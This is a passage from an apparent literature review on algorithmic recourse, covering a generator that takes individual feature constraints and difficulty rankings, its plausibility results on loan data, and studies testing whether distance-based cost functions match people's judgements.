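The methods described so far learn or guess each person's costs, then solve a new problem for that person. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, from April 2026, instead gives each person's preferences to a trained generator. This generator extends CARMA, which accounts for how features affect each other. Before receiving advice, people mark the features they can't change and rank or score the others by difficulty. The generator trains on randomly drawn preferences of every kind, so it can serve new people without retraining.

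The paper separates what a person cannot do from what they would find hard. The generator never recommends acting on a feature marked as impossible. A feature ranked as hard only receives a higher weight in the cost:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · ((r − 1)/(r_max − 1))^α

where r is the feature's rank, r_max is the highest rank, and α sets how quickly the weight rises. With four features and weights from 1 to 7, α = 1 gives weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and α = 2 gives 1, 1.67, 3.67 and 7. Suppose an applicant could succeed by changing either the fourth feature or both the second and the third, each by one unit. The costs are 7 and 8 when α = 1, but 7 and 5.33 when α = 2. The applicant's ranking is the same in both cases, and the designer's choice of α decides the advice. Ranking a feature last also doesn't rule it out, and the generator still recommends acting on some people's least preferred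 features.

Marking features as impossible has a larger effect. The paper compares the generator with a per-person search that knows the true equations and accepts only plausible states, meaning states at least as likely as the person's present one. These are the results on artificial loan data:

| Features the person can change | Search: recourse found | Generator: valid | Generator: plausible |
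|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99.1% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

The search finds no recourse for most people who can change only one feature. The generator still returns a recommendation for nearly all of them, but it often describes an unlikely person. The average cost of valid recourse hardly rises in either case, so reporting only cost would hide the problem. On the real borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, the generator's validity fell from 88% to 75% when each person could change only a random subset of features.

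All these preferences were randomly generated, and the paper acknowledges that sampling can't replace real feedback. It also found that personal limits can reveal differences in cost and plausibility between social groups that a shared cost function hides.

### Whether assumed costs match people's judgements

Most recourse methods equate the cost of an action with some form of distance. Karimi and colleagues illustrate how cost and distance differ with a person who takes too much headache medicine and still has the headache. This person has done more than someone who took the right dose, but has moved a smaller distance towards being well.

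Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested the usual assumption on 362 participants. Whether people accepted a recommendation did not correlate with its distance from their present state. Their willingness to act on it was highest at the smallest distance and otherwise constant. This gives some support for recommending the closest accepted state, but none for using distance to rank the alternatives. Exact matching also looks even stricter as a measure of a generator, since people may be just as willing to follow the tenth-closest recommendation as the second. The study measured distance between features, so the result may not apply to the price of a named programme, and people who are willing to follow a plan may not carry it out.

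*Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025) proposes an objective that also considers how relevant the changed features are to the decision criteria. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) uses four measures to compare how well popular cost functions meet the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods based on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only when language models replaced human judges and supplied many more comparisons. That solves the shortage of comparisons, but a language model's answers are still guesses about what an applicant would find hard.

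Ahmed and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared in June 2026, still prefer recourse that changes few features because they consider it simpler to understand and carry out. The food recommendations are a counterexample, since eating one more food is simple but changes many features.

The 2022 paper on preference elicitation explains why tests on real applicants are rare. Researchers would need a realistic situation in which people feel a machine has treated them unfairly in something that matters to them. Naggita and colleagues also leave a user study to future work.

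A lender or counsellor already sees people who have been refused, and could run a simpler test by showing each of them two valid packages, recording which one they choose, and counting how often the cost table predicts the choice. If the table is right for 55 out of 100 people, the true rate could be between 45% and 65%, so the table may be no better than chance. If it is right for 80, it is a reasonable basis for training a generator, at least for people like those who took part.
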